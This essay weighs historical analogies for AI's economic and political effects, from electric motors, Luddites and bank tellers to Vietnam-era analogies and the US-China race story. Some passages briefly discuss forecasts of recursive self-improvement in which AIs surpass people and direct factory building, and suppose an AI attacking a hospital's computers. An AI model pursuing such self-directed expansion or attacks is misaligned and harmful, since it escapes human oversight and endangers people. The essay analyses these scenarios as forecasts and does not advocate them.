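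The guide also makes the thesis harder to test. Narayanan and Kapoor expect slow effects even if models improve rapidly, so they say that neither a disappointing model nor a breakthrough should change anyone's mind. They concede that AI feels faster than earlier technologies for good reason, since AI companies release each new capability to everyone at once, whereas personal computers reached people gradually as prices fell. But people don't always use the capabilities they have access to. Almost a year after ChatGPT first offered "thinking" models, which reason at length before answering, fewer than 1 percent of its users chose them on any given day.

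Narayanan and Kapoor admit in a footnote that they are more likely to be wrong if AI achieves *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI systems build better AI systems, which build better ones still. In 2025 they thought researchers were nowhere close to this. In the July talk *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) calls it achievable in the laboratory and says that the framework holds "unless and until" something of this kind breaks the pattern. Narayanan doesn't expect self-improvement to put everyone out of work, because the remaining obstacles are outside the laboratory. A new medical treatment, for example, often needs 10 to 15 years of clinical trials. This is a substantial revision, because the argument now depends less on what AI can't do and more on how slowly everything around it changes.

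### Can AI do the adapting?

People had to redesign factories around the electric motor, which took forty years. An AI that could do the work of engineers, lawyers and management consultants could do much of the redesigning itself, and once one copy had learned how to reorganize an insurance office, its developer could give that knowledge to every other copy. This is a serious objection to the analogy because it addresses one cause of the delay, but there are others. Patients in a clinical trial wouldn't respond to treatment faster if an AI designed the trial, and managers may not want software to reorganize their departments.

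*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) predicted that superhuman AI would have a greater impact over the following decade than the Industrial Revolution did. In its scenario, a company uses its AI models to speed up its own research. This produces better models, which speed up the research further, until AIs far surpass people and direct the construction of new factories.

The forecasts behind the scenario have changed a good deal since it was published. At that time, 2027 was the single most likely year forecast for AI that matches people in every area, but the median estimates were later. In April 2026, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. The term means a system so useful that an AI company would sooner lay off all its software engineers than stop using it. In August,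 Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) moved their dates only slightly earlier in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*.

The forecasts changed much more in the November update. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" to arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. The term means AI that a company would choose over a team of the best human researchers working without AI. Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo had given it only a 50 percent chance of arriving before 2029. The group's estimates of the chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 range from 35 to 65 percent.

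Their main reason was a report by METR. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic and concluded that the company's AI progress, measured by scores on well-specified tests, was roughly twice as fast as in previous years. The researchers wouldn't be surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3, and guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues conclude that AI is making progress about 1.7 times as fast (two to the power of 0.8). In August, the most aggressive version of their model had given less than a 4 percent chance of such a large effect by November.

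They then extended several trends, including how much Anthropic's staff say AI helps them and how much of the company's research AI has automated. Most of these methods put the arrival of the superhuman researcher between mid-2027 and mid-2028. But the methods rely on much of the same evidence, so their agreement supports the forecast less than it seems to. Anthropic also redacted the most important evidence from METR's report, saying that evidence could help competitors. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi takes the danger very seriously but puts the chance of a superhuman researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50 percent.

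### Two readings of the same figures

About a quarter of American businesses use AI, according to Census Bureau figures in Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026). More than 60 percent of computing and publishing firms do. Gallup found in the third quarter of 2026 that 53 percent of employees used AI at work at least a few times a year, but only 16 percent used it daily. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, 37 percent of companies reported any effect on operating profit, the same share as before.

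These numbers aren't directly comparable to David's. A business counts as using AI if one employee uses it to draft letters, whereas David measured how much of a factory's power came from electric motors. The share of work that AI does would be a closer match.

| Finding | Reading of someone who expects slow change | Reading of someone who expects fast change |
|---|---|---|
| A quarter of businesses use AI | Most have barely started, four years after ChatGPT | Self-improvement needs only a few AI companies, and they use AI heavily |
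| The share reporting an effect on profit is flat | Firms have bought the motor and kept the belts | Today's AI still needs supervision, and better AI won't |
| Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled | Tests measure tasks with clear answers, where AI is strongest | AI has started to speed up its own development |

Better capability data doesn't settle the matter either. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures. But Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* points out that tasks that are easier to measure with a standard test tend to resemble professional work less. Narayanan's team found that over about two years, AI agents became much more accurate, while their reliability improved by only five or ten percentage points. Reliability includes whether an agent that succeeds at a task once will succeed again. An employer can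 give an agent 70 percent of the work if it always succeeds at the same 70 percent, but not if it fails unpredictably 30 percent of the time.

Whether AI research keeps getting faster would help show which side is right. Suppose AI makes a fraction *f* of the work instantaneous and leaves the rest unchanged. The whole job then goes 1 ÷ (1 − *f*) times as fast. Narayanan estimates that writing and debugging code was only about a third of software engineering to begin with, so automating all of it would make the job at most 1.5 times as fast. A speedup of 1.7 requires *f* to be at least 41 percent, and a tenfold speedup requires 90 percent. If METR's central estimate is right, AI is probably already helping with more than code at Anthropic, though easier coding may also let researchers run better experiments. A speedup that levels off near two would suggest that human judgment is a bottleneck,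 while one that reached five or ten would be very hard to reconcile with that view. Zvi notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic also redacted METR's analysis of possible bottlenecks.

Researchers can also test judgment directly. Narayanan's team gives agents a few thousand dollars and a problem that human researchers have worked on but not yet published, and asks those researchers to judge the result. In a July 2026 study by Kirgis and colleagues, *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, agents did all the engineering on two such problems, but the human researchers rejected both results. Narayanan said in July that AI seemed nowhere close to the great leaps of human creativity. AI has since proved several famous conjectures in mathematics, which makes his claim harder to defend, although a proof is easier to check than most research.

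Evidence about whether adaptation is slow will have to come from workplaces. Software companies are a good early case because coding agents are already capable and popular. Narayanan says that even in software, the final stage of reorganization has not really begun. If most software companies rebuilt themselves around AI by 2029, a forty-year delay elsewhere would look much less likely.

Both sides could also be partly right. Narayanan and Kapoor say the two outlooks are hard to combine, but Narayanan's talk treats self-improvement and economic transformation as separate developments. AI might take over AI research in 2027 while courts and hospitals change little before 2040. Growth statistics might then resemble those of the electric age, but people worried about catastrophe would still have reason to worry, because an AI could attack a hospital's computers even if the hospital hadn't adopted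 it.

### Were the Luddites wrong?

Slow change can still be hard on workers. In 1811, stocking knitters around Nottingham began smashing their employers' machines in the name of an imaginary leader, Ned Ludd. The movement spread to Yorkshire, where men who finished woolen cloth by hand attacked shearing frames, and to Lancashire, where crowds attacked power looms. Parliament made machine-breaking punishable by death in 1812, the government sent about 12,000 troops, and in January 1813 the authorities hanged 17 men at York.

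The modern meaning of "Luddite", someone who fears new technology, fits the Nottingham knitters badly. Their knitting frames had been invented in the sixteenth century, and the knitters objected to employers who used the frames to make shoddy stockings and who hired people without apprenticeships. The historian Eric Hobsbawm called such attacks on machines "collective bargaining by riot". The modern meaning fits the Yorkshire cloth finishers better, because shearing frames did replace them. Machines caused only some of the distress, since a long war with France had also closed export markets and bad harvests had made bread expensive.

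People who think the Luddites misunderstood progress can cite them to dismiss workers' fears about AI, while people who think they wanted a say in how employers used machines can cite them to support unions that bargain over AI. Neither view establishes whether the Luddites were right about their own prospects.

The economic historian Robert Allen compared output per worker in Britain with real wages (wages adjusted for prices). The last row of the table combines his two periods.

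| Period | Output per worker | Real wages |
|---|---|---|
| 1780–1840 | +46% | +12% |
| 1840–1900 | +90% | +123% |
| 1780–1900 | +177% | +150% |

Over the full 120 years, British workers received most of the benefit. But from 1780 to 1840, wages rose by an average of about 0.2 percent a year, and somebody who started work at 15 at the beginning of that period would have been 75 by 1840. Allen calls this period "Engels' pause", after Friedrich Engels, who described the misery of industrial Manchester in 1845, shortly before wages improved.

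Allen argues that the new machines made capital more profitable, so owners took a growing share of income. They invested much of it, and eventually there was enough machinery per worker to raise wages. Other historians give more weight to population growth, war and the price of food. Gregory Clark uses a different price index and finds that wages rose sooner, so the length of the pause is uncertain.

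Some people also lost much more than an average shows. Britain had about 240,000 handloom weavers in the 1820s and about 43,000 by 1850, and their pay had more than halved since the first years of the century. Many of the new factory jobs went to women and children, at low wages.

If Allen is right, British wages caught up because the new machinery needed people to run it. Wages would catch up again only if AI also left people with work of that kind. Narayanan thinks it will, and compares future office workers to crane operators, who control a machine that does the heavy lifting.

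### Horses and engines

The economist Wassily Leontief compared workers with horses in the early 1980s to explain why computers might differ from earlier machines. The number of horses and mules in the United States grew about sixfold between 1840 and 1900, even as steam locomotives spread, partly because railroads needed wagons to carry goods to and from stations. A historian in 1900 could have concluded from seventy years of evidence that engines create work for horses. The number reached roughly 25 million in the 1910s, but trucks, cars and tractors then took over the short trips and farm work, and by 1960 only about 3 million were left.

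Clark points out that horses could always have kept their jobs at some wage, but that wage fell below the cost of their feed. The same could happen to people. Economists often reply to fears of automation that people will always have a comparative advantage in something, meaning a task at which their disadvantage relative to machines is smallest. This is true, but the task may not pay enough to live on.

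Unlike horses, workers can vote and learn new occupations, and some own shares in the companies that profit from machines. Learning new work helps only if AI doesn't learn it just as quickly. Votes and shares could keep people out of poverty even if they had no work, though many people own little or nothing. The horse comparison is therefore a better argument about wages than about human welfare, and it applies only if AI eventually does nearly everything people do for pay.

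### Cash machines and bank tellers

Optimists prefer the example of the bank teller. In his July 2026 talk, Narayanan says that cash machines made branches cheaper to run, so American banks opened more branches and employed more tellers. That was true for decades. The approximate figures below come from the economist David Autor for 1980 and 2010, and from the Bureau of Labor Statistics for 2023.

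| Year | Tellers | Change since 1980 | Tellers per 1,000 US jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1980 | 500,000 | | 5.5 |
| 2010 | 550,000 | +10% | 4.2 |
| 2023 | 350,000 | −30% | 2.2 |

By 2010, the number of bank tellers had grown despite the spread of ATMs, although tellers had become a smaller share of the workforce. By 2023, the number of tellers had fallen.

The usual explanation for the growth comes from the economist James Bessen. Between 1988 and 2004, the number of tellers in an average urban branch fell from 20 to 13, while the number of urban branches rose by 43 percent. These figures imply that the extra branches made up for most of the lost jobs, but that the total number of urban tellers still fell by about 7 percent. Cash machines were also not the only reason banks opened more branches. States and Congress loosened the rules on where banks could open them in the 1980s and 1990s, and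 the population was growing.

The later fall has several possible causes:

- Smartphones and online banking let customers pay bills and deposit checks without visiting a branch, which a cash machine had never done. On this account, the technology that replaced part of the job helped tellers, and the one that removed the need for the visit hurt them.
- Banks merged and cut costs after the financial crisis of 2008. They have closed roughly a fifth of their branches since about 2010. The number of tellers fell by more than a third, so closures alone can't explain it.
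- Some of the work moved to employees with other titles. The Burning Glass Institute's *Introducing* tracks how the skills in advertisements for tellers changed between 2010 and 2024. If banks now call some of these people "universal bankers", who also open accounts and sell loans, the fall in teller jobs overstates the loss of work.

If smartphones were the main cause, the case suggests that workers do well while a machine does part of their job and badly once it makes the whole job unnecessary. The years of growth would then be a poor guide to AI that can do entire jobs. If mergers mattered more, we can learn less about technology from the fall.

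Radiologists are a newer example of the optimistic story. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that AI would surpass them within five years and that hospitals should stop training them. Thompson reported in May 2026 that their employment and wages were still rising. Hinton was plainly wrong about the date, but ten good years don't show that radiologists' jobs are safe. American banks began installing cash machines around 1970, and the number of tellers didn't begin its lasting decline until about forty years later.

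### The missing office jobs

In November 2026 the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US estimated that the United States had 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than if growth had continued at its 2005–2019 pace. Irwin and Brown (2026) report in *1m+ missing jobs* that white-collar employment had fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, to about 31.9 million, while the rest of the economy had added 4.4 million jobs. The researchers say that employers mostly stopped hiring rather than laying off workers.

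The figure of 1.5 million jobs comes from a comparison with a counterfactual, and more than half of those jobs never existed. The researchers caution that AI may not explain the whole gap, because interest rates rose and companies had hired too many people during the pandemic. A trend that ends in 2019 doesn't reflect either change.

The timing is also evidence against AI as the main cause. Employment in these industries peaked only five months after ChatGPT appeared, when few companies had made serious use of it. Axios' *The office job decline may solve a mystery of the 2020s economy* (2026) says the decline started long before advances in AI threatened widespread job losses. Axios' *White-collar jobs are under pressure, but the labor market is fine* (2026) reports that the same industries had added an average of 49,000 jobs a month over the previous decade and then lost an average of 19,000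 a month. Their output kept growing while they employed fewer people. AI could still have prolonged the decline, even though it didn't start it.

The evidence on entry-level jobs points a little more directly to AI. In industries that use AI widely, the entry-level share of job postings in the year to June 2026 was 3 to 8 percent below its 2021–2026 average. The share hardly changed in the economy as a whole. SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford, also finds some evidence that AI is reducing demand for young white-collar workers. But industries that use AI may differ in other ways, such as having hired more people during the pandemic.

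The cause also matters to the dispute about speed. If AI caused most of the gap, it is affecting employment much sooner than the history of electric motors suggests. If interest rates and the pandemic did, the figures are compatible with either slow change or fast change that hasn't happened yet.

### Whose welfare, and by when?

Total output grew in the industrial cases over both short and long periods, but whether workers gained depends on which workers one includes and the end date one chooses.

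| Case | Workers gained, counting... | Workers lost, or gained little, counting... |
|---|---|---|
| British industry | average wages from 1780 to 1900 | average wages from 1780 to 1840, or handloom weavers |
| Cash machines | teller jobs from 1980 to 2010 | teller jobs from 1980 to 2023 |
| US office work since 2023 | people who kept their jobs as output grew | graduates looking for a first job |

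Counting people outside Britain changes the first case again. British mills sold cheap cloth around the world, but they also took markets from weavers in India, and enslaved people in the American South grew much of the mills' cotton. Allen's wage figures don't include the Indian weavers or the enslaved people.

The long-run gains are a good argument against banning a machine forever, but a poor one for telling the people it displaces to be patient, because the weavers of 1820 did not live to earn the higher wages of 1900. Governments can compensate displaced workers or help them find other work. Gene Sperling, who advised three American presidents on the economy, wants to use revenue from AI's productivity gains to create jobs in caregiving, education and public services, and he puts full employment ahead of cash payments.

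The speed of change affects how well any of this could work. American banks cut the number of tellers by about 3.4 percent a year between 2010 and 2023. They could make much of that cut by not replacing tellers who moved on, since 64 percent get a promotion within three years, although many of those moves are to slightly different teller jobs. If Lifland and colleagues are right about 2027, employers could face a similar choice about cutting staff across most office work within a few years, and ordinary turnover would be far too slow to absorb the cuts.

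## Who chooses the comparisons, and do they change decisions?

A writer can use the history of bank tellers to reassure workers about AI by ending it in 2010, or to alarm them by ending it in 2023. Schlott (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Is Scary*, a commentary from the libertarian Cato Institute, calls history a "helpful guide" and concludes that technology makes lives better. Readers may wonder whether Schlott drew that conclusion from the history or chose the history to support it. Political scientists have argued over the same question about wars, where they can compare leaders' speeches with what those leaders said in private.

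### Three analogies for Vietnam

In 1965 President Johnson began sustained bombing of North Vietnam and sent large numbers of troops to fight in the South. His advisers compared the situation with three earlier events. At Munich in 1938, Britain and France let Hitler take part of Czechoslovakia, and war came anyway. In Korea in 1950, the United States saved South Korea from a communist invasion, but China entered the war when American forces approached its border. At Dien Bien Phu in 1954, Vietnamese communists captured a French garrison, and France gave up the war.

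Khong (1992), in *Analogies at War*, argues that these comparisons helped officials make the decision as well as defend it. He writes that an analogy can define a problem, show what is at stake, suggest a response, and help people judge whether that response would succeed, whether it is morally right and how dangerous it is. The comparison with Korea did all six. It suggested that North Vietnam was an aggressor, that losing would encourage communists elsewhere, that American troops could save South Vietnam and were right to try, and that the main danger was China.

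Khong interviewed senior officials and read declassified records of their discussions to test whether analogies only sell decisions. If that were true, officials would use them mainly in public, but they also used them in private. At a White House meeting in July 1965, for example, Henry Cabot Lodge, who was about to return to Saigon as ambassador, compared hesitation over Vietnam with Munich.

Khong also checked whether the analogies matched the policy Johnson chose. Munich can explain why the United States fought, but it would have equally justified the heavier bombing that military leaders wanted. Korea can also explain why Johnson escalated gradually, because officials who remembered 1950 feared that too much force would lead China to intervene again.

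George Ball, a senior State Department official, instead used Dien Bien Phu to warn that the Americans could lose as the French had. He also attacked the Korean analogy, arguing that South Korea had a stable government and faced an open invasion, while South Vietnam had a weak government and faced a guerrilla war. The national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, answered with a memo on how the American position differed from the French one. Officials looked harder for differences when an analogy counted against their policy.

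The use of analogies in private is weaker evidence that they shape decisions than it seems, because officials have to persuade their colleagues too. The argument about gradual escalation is better, since an analogy used only to persuade wouldn't need to match the details of the policy. But North Vietnam bordered China, which had tested its first atomic bomb in October 1964, so officials had reason to be careful even if they had never thought about Korea.

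### The case that analogies only justify

Taylor and Rourke (1995), in *Historical Analogies in the Congressional Foreign Policy Process*, tested whether the Munich and Vietnam analogies influenced members of Congress before the 1991 Gulf War. They concluded that politicians mostly use analogies as "post-hoc justifications for policy choices determined by ideology and partisanship". The vote to authorize the war fits that view, since only 5 of the 211 Republicans who voted opposed it, compared with 70 percent of Democrats.

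Presidents have also been selective about invoking Munich. Historians Against the War's *The Munich Analogy and the Persian Gulf War* points out that they avoided mentioning it when a firm stand might have meant war with the Soviet Union or China. Eisenhower didn't invoke it in 1956, when Soviet troops crushed the Hungarian uprising. The case resembled Munich, since a large dictatorship was attacking a small neighbor, but he didn't want to intervene. This is good evidence about what presidents said but weaker evidence about what they thought, because a president who had Munich in mind might still have kept quiet about it.

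The two views may apply to different people. Members of Congress had to vote yes or no, and their parties gave them strong guidance on how to vote. Johnson's advisers had to choose among several ways of fighting, which left more room for history to influence them.

The occupation of Iraq shows how an analogy can be both convenient and influential. David and Prémont's *Bad Analogical Reasoning and Post-War Operations in Iraq After 2003* describes how the Bush administration modeled its plans on Germany after 1945. American officials purged members of Saddam Hussein's Baath Party from public jobs, as the Allies had purged Nazis, and dissolved the Iraqi army. On a flight to Baghdad in 2003, an adviser noticed that every colleague who was reading had a new book about the occupation of Germany or Japan, and none had one about Iraq. Their private reading suggests that they took the comparison seriously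 themselves and did not use it only to persuade the public.

But David and Prémont also think officials preferred Germany partly because nation-building had succeeded there. The United States had few other such successes, and an administration starting a war by choice needed one. The officials seem to have picked the analogy partly because it suited them, and then followed it.

### Oppenheimer's birthday

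People building AI have compared themselves with the scientists of the Manhattan Project. In 2019 Sam Altman told Cade Metz of the *New York Times* that OpenAI aspired to the project's level of ambition, and mentioned that he shares a birthday with J. Robert Oppenheimer, who directed the Los Alamos laboratory. Geoffrey Hinton used to explain why he worked on a potentially dangerous technology by paraphrasing Oppenheimer's remark that scientists go ahead when something is "technically sweet", but he had stopped by the time he left Google in 2023. That year Kevin Roose, also of the *Times*, found employees at Anthropic who compared themselves to modern-day Oppenheimers.

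AI developers who compare themselves to Oppenheimer admit that AI is dangerous, but they also flatter themselves. The comparison implies that their product is as important as the atomic bomb, which investors may like to hear, and that thoughtful people are in charge of the work. The choice of scientist matters because Oppenheimer finished the bomb and worried about it afterward. A developer who identified with Joseph Rotblat, who resigned from the Manhattan Project, would have to consider resigning too.

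In his October 2026 newsletter *Chartbook 477 Against historic normalization*, the historian Adam Tooze objects to comparing the AI industry with the Manhattan Project. He contrasts "ascetic bombmakers wrestling with their souls" with an industry driven by enormous private fortunes and risky debt, and repeats a colleague's observation that canceling the Manhattan Project would not have crashed the stock market. This difference matters for whether AI development could stop, because the physicists could follow their consciences without endangering anybody's pension, while AI executives who stopped would face investors with a great deal to lose.

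### Who gained from the race with China?

Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces how technology companies promoted the idea that the United States is in an AI race with China. In 2018, when senators were considering new rules after a privacy scandal at Facebook, Mark Zuckerberg warned that restricting technology such as facial recognition would leave American companies behind Chinese ones. The investor Marc Andreessen, in an essay opposing safety regulation, called Chinese dominance the greatest risk of AI. In January 2025, the day after attending President Trump's inauguration, Alexandr Wang of the data company Scale AI ran a full-page newspaper advertisement telling him that America had to win "the AI War".

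Some of the people who spread this message did well from the policies they recommended:

- The Pentagon's request for AI funding rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024. Wang's company and Palantir, which sells software to armed forces, had both pushed for an increase.
- Scale AI won a $249 million defense deal in 2022, and Palantir won contracts worth up to $10 billion.
- Leopold Aschenbrenner called for a trillion-dollar build-out of computing and energy to beat China in *Situational Awareness*. Shortly afterward he started a hedge fund that invests mainly in energy, chips and data centers, and it now reportedly manages more than $1.5 billion.

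These facts show a motive for telling the race story, but they don't show that the story brought in the money. The Pentagon had its own reasons to buy AI, and China had announced in 2017 that it aimed to lead the world in AI by 2030. Some of the resulting policies also hurt American companies. The export controls of October 2022 cost NVIDIA sales in one of its largest markets. Transformer reports that several of the officials behind those controls had long worried about advanced AI, including one who had studied threats to human survival at Oxford. People who believed the race story and people looking for contracts said much the same things, and we can't tell them apart by the timing of the contracts.

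The publication also has a stake in the argument, which it discloses. Its main funder, then called Open Philanthropy, supported two of the research organizations that appear to have shaped President Biden's China policy.

A speaker's interest doesn't make a comparison false. Thomas, who worked on Y2K for Deloitte, profited from fear of the bug, but his example of an anti-aircraft missile that would not have fired is still evidence. Interest does affect how much weight to give somebody's word. If a defense contractor would warn about China whether or not China was racing, we learn nothing new from the warning, though we might from the facts behind it. For example, Wang told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States, which anyone can try to check. Transformer's best argument against the race story is that it misrepresents what China is trying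 to do. If that is right, the story would be wrong even if nobody had profited from it.

Money can also affect which comparisons people hear. Few companies would pay for a full-page advertisement comparing AI with the ozone treaty, so the race comparison's popularity is poor evidence that it is the best one. Stone (2026) writes in *Narrative Frames* that calling AI a "race" emphasizes speed at the expense of safety, which suits companies that want fewer rules.

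### Do comparisons hide a happy ending?

Comfort is another motive. Tooze argues that people who feel uncertain reach for history and usually choose a story that ends well, even if they don't mention the ending. In these stories, fascism lost, the nuclear arms race stayed under control, and the West won the Cold War. People talk about the Manhattan Project more than about Hiroshima and Nagasaki. He thinks this habit leads people to underestimate how dangerous and how new the present is.

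Tooze says that comparisons are comforting "more often than not". The Bush administration's choice of Germany over Vietnam or Afghanistan fits this well, but Yudkowsky and Soares's comparisons of AI with Chernobyl and lost space probes don't, and neither does Leontief's comparison of workers with horses. Tooze's claim allows for exceptions, but he supports it with examples rather than a count, and someone who collected alarming analogies could make an equally good list.

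Another, simpler reason historical comparisons tend to end better than the worst forecasts for AI is that humanity has survived every event in recorded history. Anyone who fears extinction therefore has no precedent to cite, and historical cases will look reassuring on that point no matter who chooses them or why. A comparison can also be accurate even if it is comforting or profitable. The Montreal Protocol, for example, is a cheerful story supported by strong evidence.

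### Experiments on persuasion

Experimenters can avoid the problem of motive by assigning comparisons to people at random. In a 1981 study, the psychologist Thomas Gilovich asked students in a course on international conflict how the United States should respond to an imaginary crisis in which a large country threatened a small one. Some read a version with trivial reminders of the Second World War, such as a briefing in Winston Churchill Hall and refugees fleeing in boxcars. Others read a version with reminders of Vietnam, such as a briefing in Dean Rusk Hall, named after President Johnson's secretary of state, and refugees fleeing in small boats.

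Students who got the reminders of the Second World War favored more forceful intervention, although the names of buildings have no bearing on whether to fight. They did not rate the crisis as more similar to that war, so the reminders may have influenced them without their noticing. The result shows that irrelevant resemblances can affect judgment, but it gives only a rough idea of how much, because the students came from a single course and, unlike a government, had little time or reason to look for better evidence.

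In 2011 Paul Thibodeau and Lera Boroditsky reported a better-known set of five experiments, in which 1,482 participants read about rising crime in an imaginary city. One version described crime as a beast preying on the city and the other as a virus infecting it. In the first experiment, 74 percent of those who read about a beast proposed tougher law enforcement, compared with 56 percent of those who read about a virus. That gap of 18 percentage points was larger than the gap between Republicans and Democrats. Hardly anyone mentioned the metaphor when asked what had influenced them.

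Other researchers had trouble reproducing this. In 2014 Gerard Steen and colleagues ran four follow-up experiments, adding a version of the story with no metaphor, and found no effect of the metaphor on which policies people preferred. Thibodeau and Boroditsky replied in 2015 that public opinion about some of the listed policies had changed since their original work, and reported an effect again after accounting for this. They may be right, but an effect that depends on such details is a weak basis for claims about legislation. In 2002 Pradeep Sopory and James Dillard reviewed many experiments and found that metaphors were on average slightly more persuasive than literal language. The correlation was about 0.07, which means the metaphors accounted for about half of one percent of the variation in attitudes.

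Blair, Lendway and Schwartz (2024) tested historical analogies more directly in *Learning From Yesterday, Today*. In three experiments, 4,444 Americans read about foreign policy crises in which a president either did or did not justify a decision by citing a past event. The analogy raised the share who thought the president had chosen the best strategy by an average of 7.4 percentage points.

The 7.4-point advantage is useful to a politician, but much of it may come from giving any sensible reason rather than from the history itself. Analogies worked better than an appeal to the president's gut feeling, but no better than other reasoned justifications, such as expert advice. Prior opinions can also limit the effect. Blair and colleagues cite a study in Chile in which comparing police brutality with the Pinochet dictatorship increased support for police reform only among people already inclined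 to favor it.

In 2020, Pranav Khadpe and colleagues told 260 people that they would be working with an AI assistant, and described it with metaphors that suggested more or less skill, such as a trained professional or a toddler. The answers came from hidden human operators who didn't know which description each person had read. People who expected less skill rated the assistant more highly afterward, apparently because it exceeded their expectations. In a separate test, people were keener to try a system whose description suggested more skill, so a metaphor that attracts customers may also disappoint them. The experiment doesn't show whether comparing AI with nuclear weapons would change anyone's mind about a law, since participants were judging an assistant they had just used.

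### The comparisons people make for themselves

In *From tools to thieves*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) asked Americans to supply their own metaphors by completing the sentence "AI is like... because...". They recruited 12,933 people between May 2023 and August 2024, about 1,000 in each month they surveyed. They threw out 276 answers that looked too much like ChatGPT's and ended up with 11,790 usable metaphors. Software grouped these by meaning, and the researchers merged the groups into 20 common types, including a tool, a brain, a god, a thief and a "synthesizer", such as a chef combining ingredients.

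The researchers also used language models to score how human, warm and competent each metaphor made AI seem. Over the study, average scores rose by 34 percent for human-likeness and 41 percent for warmth. Women, older people and people of color were more likely to describe AI in human terms.

People who called AI a god or a brain tended to trust it more, and those who called it a thief tended to trust it less. Together, the types and scores accounted for 21 percent of the variation in trust and 18 percent of the variation in willingness to use AI. That is a substantial link for a single sentence, though it leaves most of the variation unexplained. It also doesn't show that metaphors affect trust. An illustrator who thinks an AI company took her work may call AI a thief because she already distrusts it. To test whether the word itself matters, researchers would have to assign it at random,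 as in the crime experiment.

Results like these are easily exaggerated when retold. Cheng and colleagues write that describing crime as a virus caused people to endorse rehabilitation over punishment. But Maas correctly notes that most people who read the virus description still proposed tougher enforcement. Stone criticizes researchers who study political speeches for relying on the authority of experiments that defined metaphors and frames differently. Stone also proposes a common list of 49 types, drawn from a database of 685 metaphors and 82 earlier studies. Shared definitions would make the studies easier to compare but wouldn't show that a speech changed a vote.

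### From metaphor to law

Maas also describes cases in which a metaphor may have influenced institutions. For more than a decade, the US military called the internet and related systems "cyberspace" and treated them as a domain of war alongside land, sea, air and space. According to Maas, this expanded the military's role in computer security and supported the creation of US Cyber Command.

A security breach, rather than the metaphor, may have prompted the new command. In 2008 a worm from an infected flash drive spread through classified military networks, and the defense secretary ordered the command's creation the following year. William Lynn, then the deputy defense secretary, later called the breach an important wake-up call. The Pentagon would probably have reorganized its defenses however it described the internet. The idea of a domain may better explain why the result was a military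 command, since the armed forces already divided their work by land, sea and air. Historians could test this by comparing countries that suffered similar attacks but described the internet differently.

Metaphors for data also point toward different laws, as Maas explains:

| Data as... | What it suggests |
|---|---|
| Oil | Whoever extracts the data owns it, and countries compete for it |
| Sunlight | Everyone should share it, and individual privacy matters less |
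| A public utility | Governments should invest in it and set up bodies to look after it |
| Labor | The people who generate it should own it |

A comparison can imply a policy without leading governments to adopt it. "Data is the new oil" was already a popular slogan when the European Union adopted its main data protection law in 2016, but that law gives people rights over information that companies have collected about them. A law based on the oil metaphor would look very different.

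In the Soviet Union, politics seems to have determined which metaphors were acceptable. In the early 1950s, official campaigns attacked cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and living things, as a "bourgeois pseudoscience". Marxist philosophers rejected the comparison between people and machines, and Maas reports that the Soviet Academy of Sciences did not recognize the term "AI" until 1987. Rejecting the comparison probably held back research. But anti-American ideology came first, so the case also supports Taylor and Rourke's view that people choose comparisons to fit their politics.

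The best evidence comes from courts, because judges publish their reasons. In the 2000s, American judges began comparing search engines with newspapers. A federal court in Delaware ruled in 2007 that it couldn't force Google to run a man's advertisements, relying partly on a Supreme Court decision that a state can't force a newspaper to print a politician's reply. In 2014 a judge in New York used similar reasoning to dismiss a suit by pro-democracy writers who accused the Chinese search engine Baidu of hiding their work. The analogy affected these rulings by bringing in the constitutional protection that newspapers already had. A judge can still decide first and look for an analogy afterward, but must explain it to appeal courts that may reject it.

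Chatbots raise the same kind of choice. Section 230, an American law, generally protects online services from liability for what their users post. If judges treat a chatbot like a search engine, its developer might get some of that protection when it links to false information. If they regard the chatbot as writing its own answers, the developer could be liable for the falsehoods it produces. Maas thinks this liability would make many chatbots much less profitable. AI companies therefore have a financial reason to prefer the comparison to a search engine.

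## Are analogies evidence, and how can one be tested?

When a judge treats a chatbot like a search engine, that analogy determines how the law will treat the chatbot, at least in that court, but a forecaster's comparison of AI with a chimpanzee has no effect on what AI will do. In 2024 the AI researcher Matthew Barnett argued that most analogies about AI risk establish almost nothing about how real AI systems behave, and that people should mostly stop relying on them.

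### The chimpanzee and the golden retriever

Barnett collected analogies from well-known people. The computer scientist Stuart Russell compared building AI to inviting a superior alien species to be our slaves, and Joe Carlsmith compared AI to an engineered virus that gets harder to contain once it escapes. Ajeya Cotra passed on a comparison with raising a lion cub or a baby chimpanzee, which may be charming when it is young but could tear your face off as an adult.

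Barnett asks why Cotra compared AI to a chimpanzee when a golden retriever would have been equally valid. He accepts the chimpanzee as a way to show that an AI could turn out badly despite a careful upbringing. But he objects that listeners come away thinking this is likely, with a detailed picture of a dangerous animal in mind and no model of how AI training works. He doesn't object to analogies that explain an idea, so his view is compatible with Hatz's finding that nuclear comparisons have uses other than prediction. But he thinks anyone who offers an analogy as evidence should search for all the relevant cases, including those that don't suit their argument.

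Several people replied that the alternatives to analogies aren't much better. Barnett had described his own expectations as a straightforward extrapolation of current trends, in which people deliberately shape AIs to fill human roles and AIs share many human concepts because they learn from human data. One commenter objected that this also rests on intuition, since it includes no explicit model or concrete predictions. Another noticed that AIs "born directly into our society" sound a lot like children, so Barnett had used an analogy without admitting it. Barnett answered that he had labeled the passage as a picture and not an argument. He was therefore not inconsistent, but people who give up analogies still need something else to reason from, and nobody has a reliable theory of what future AIs will want.

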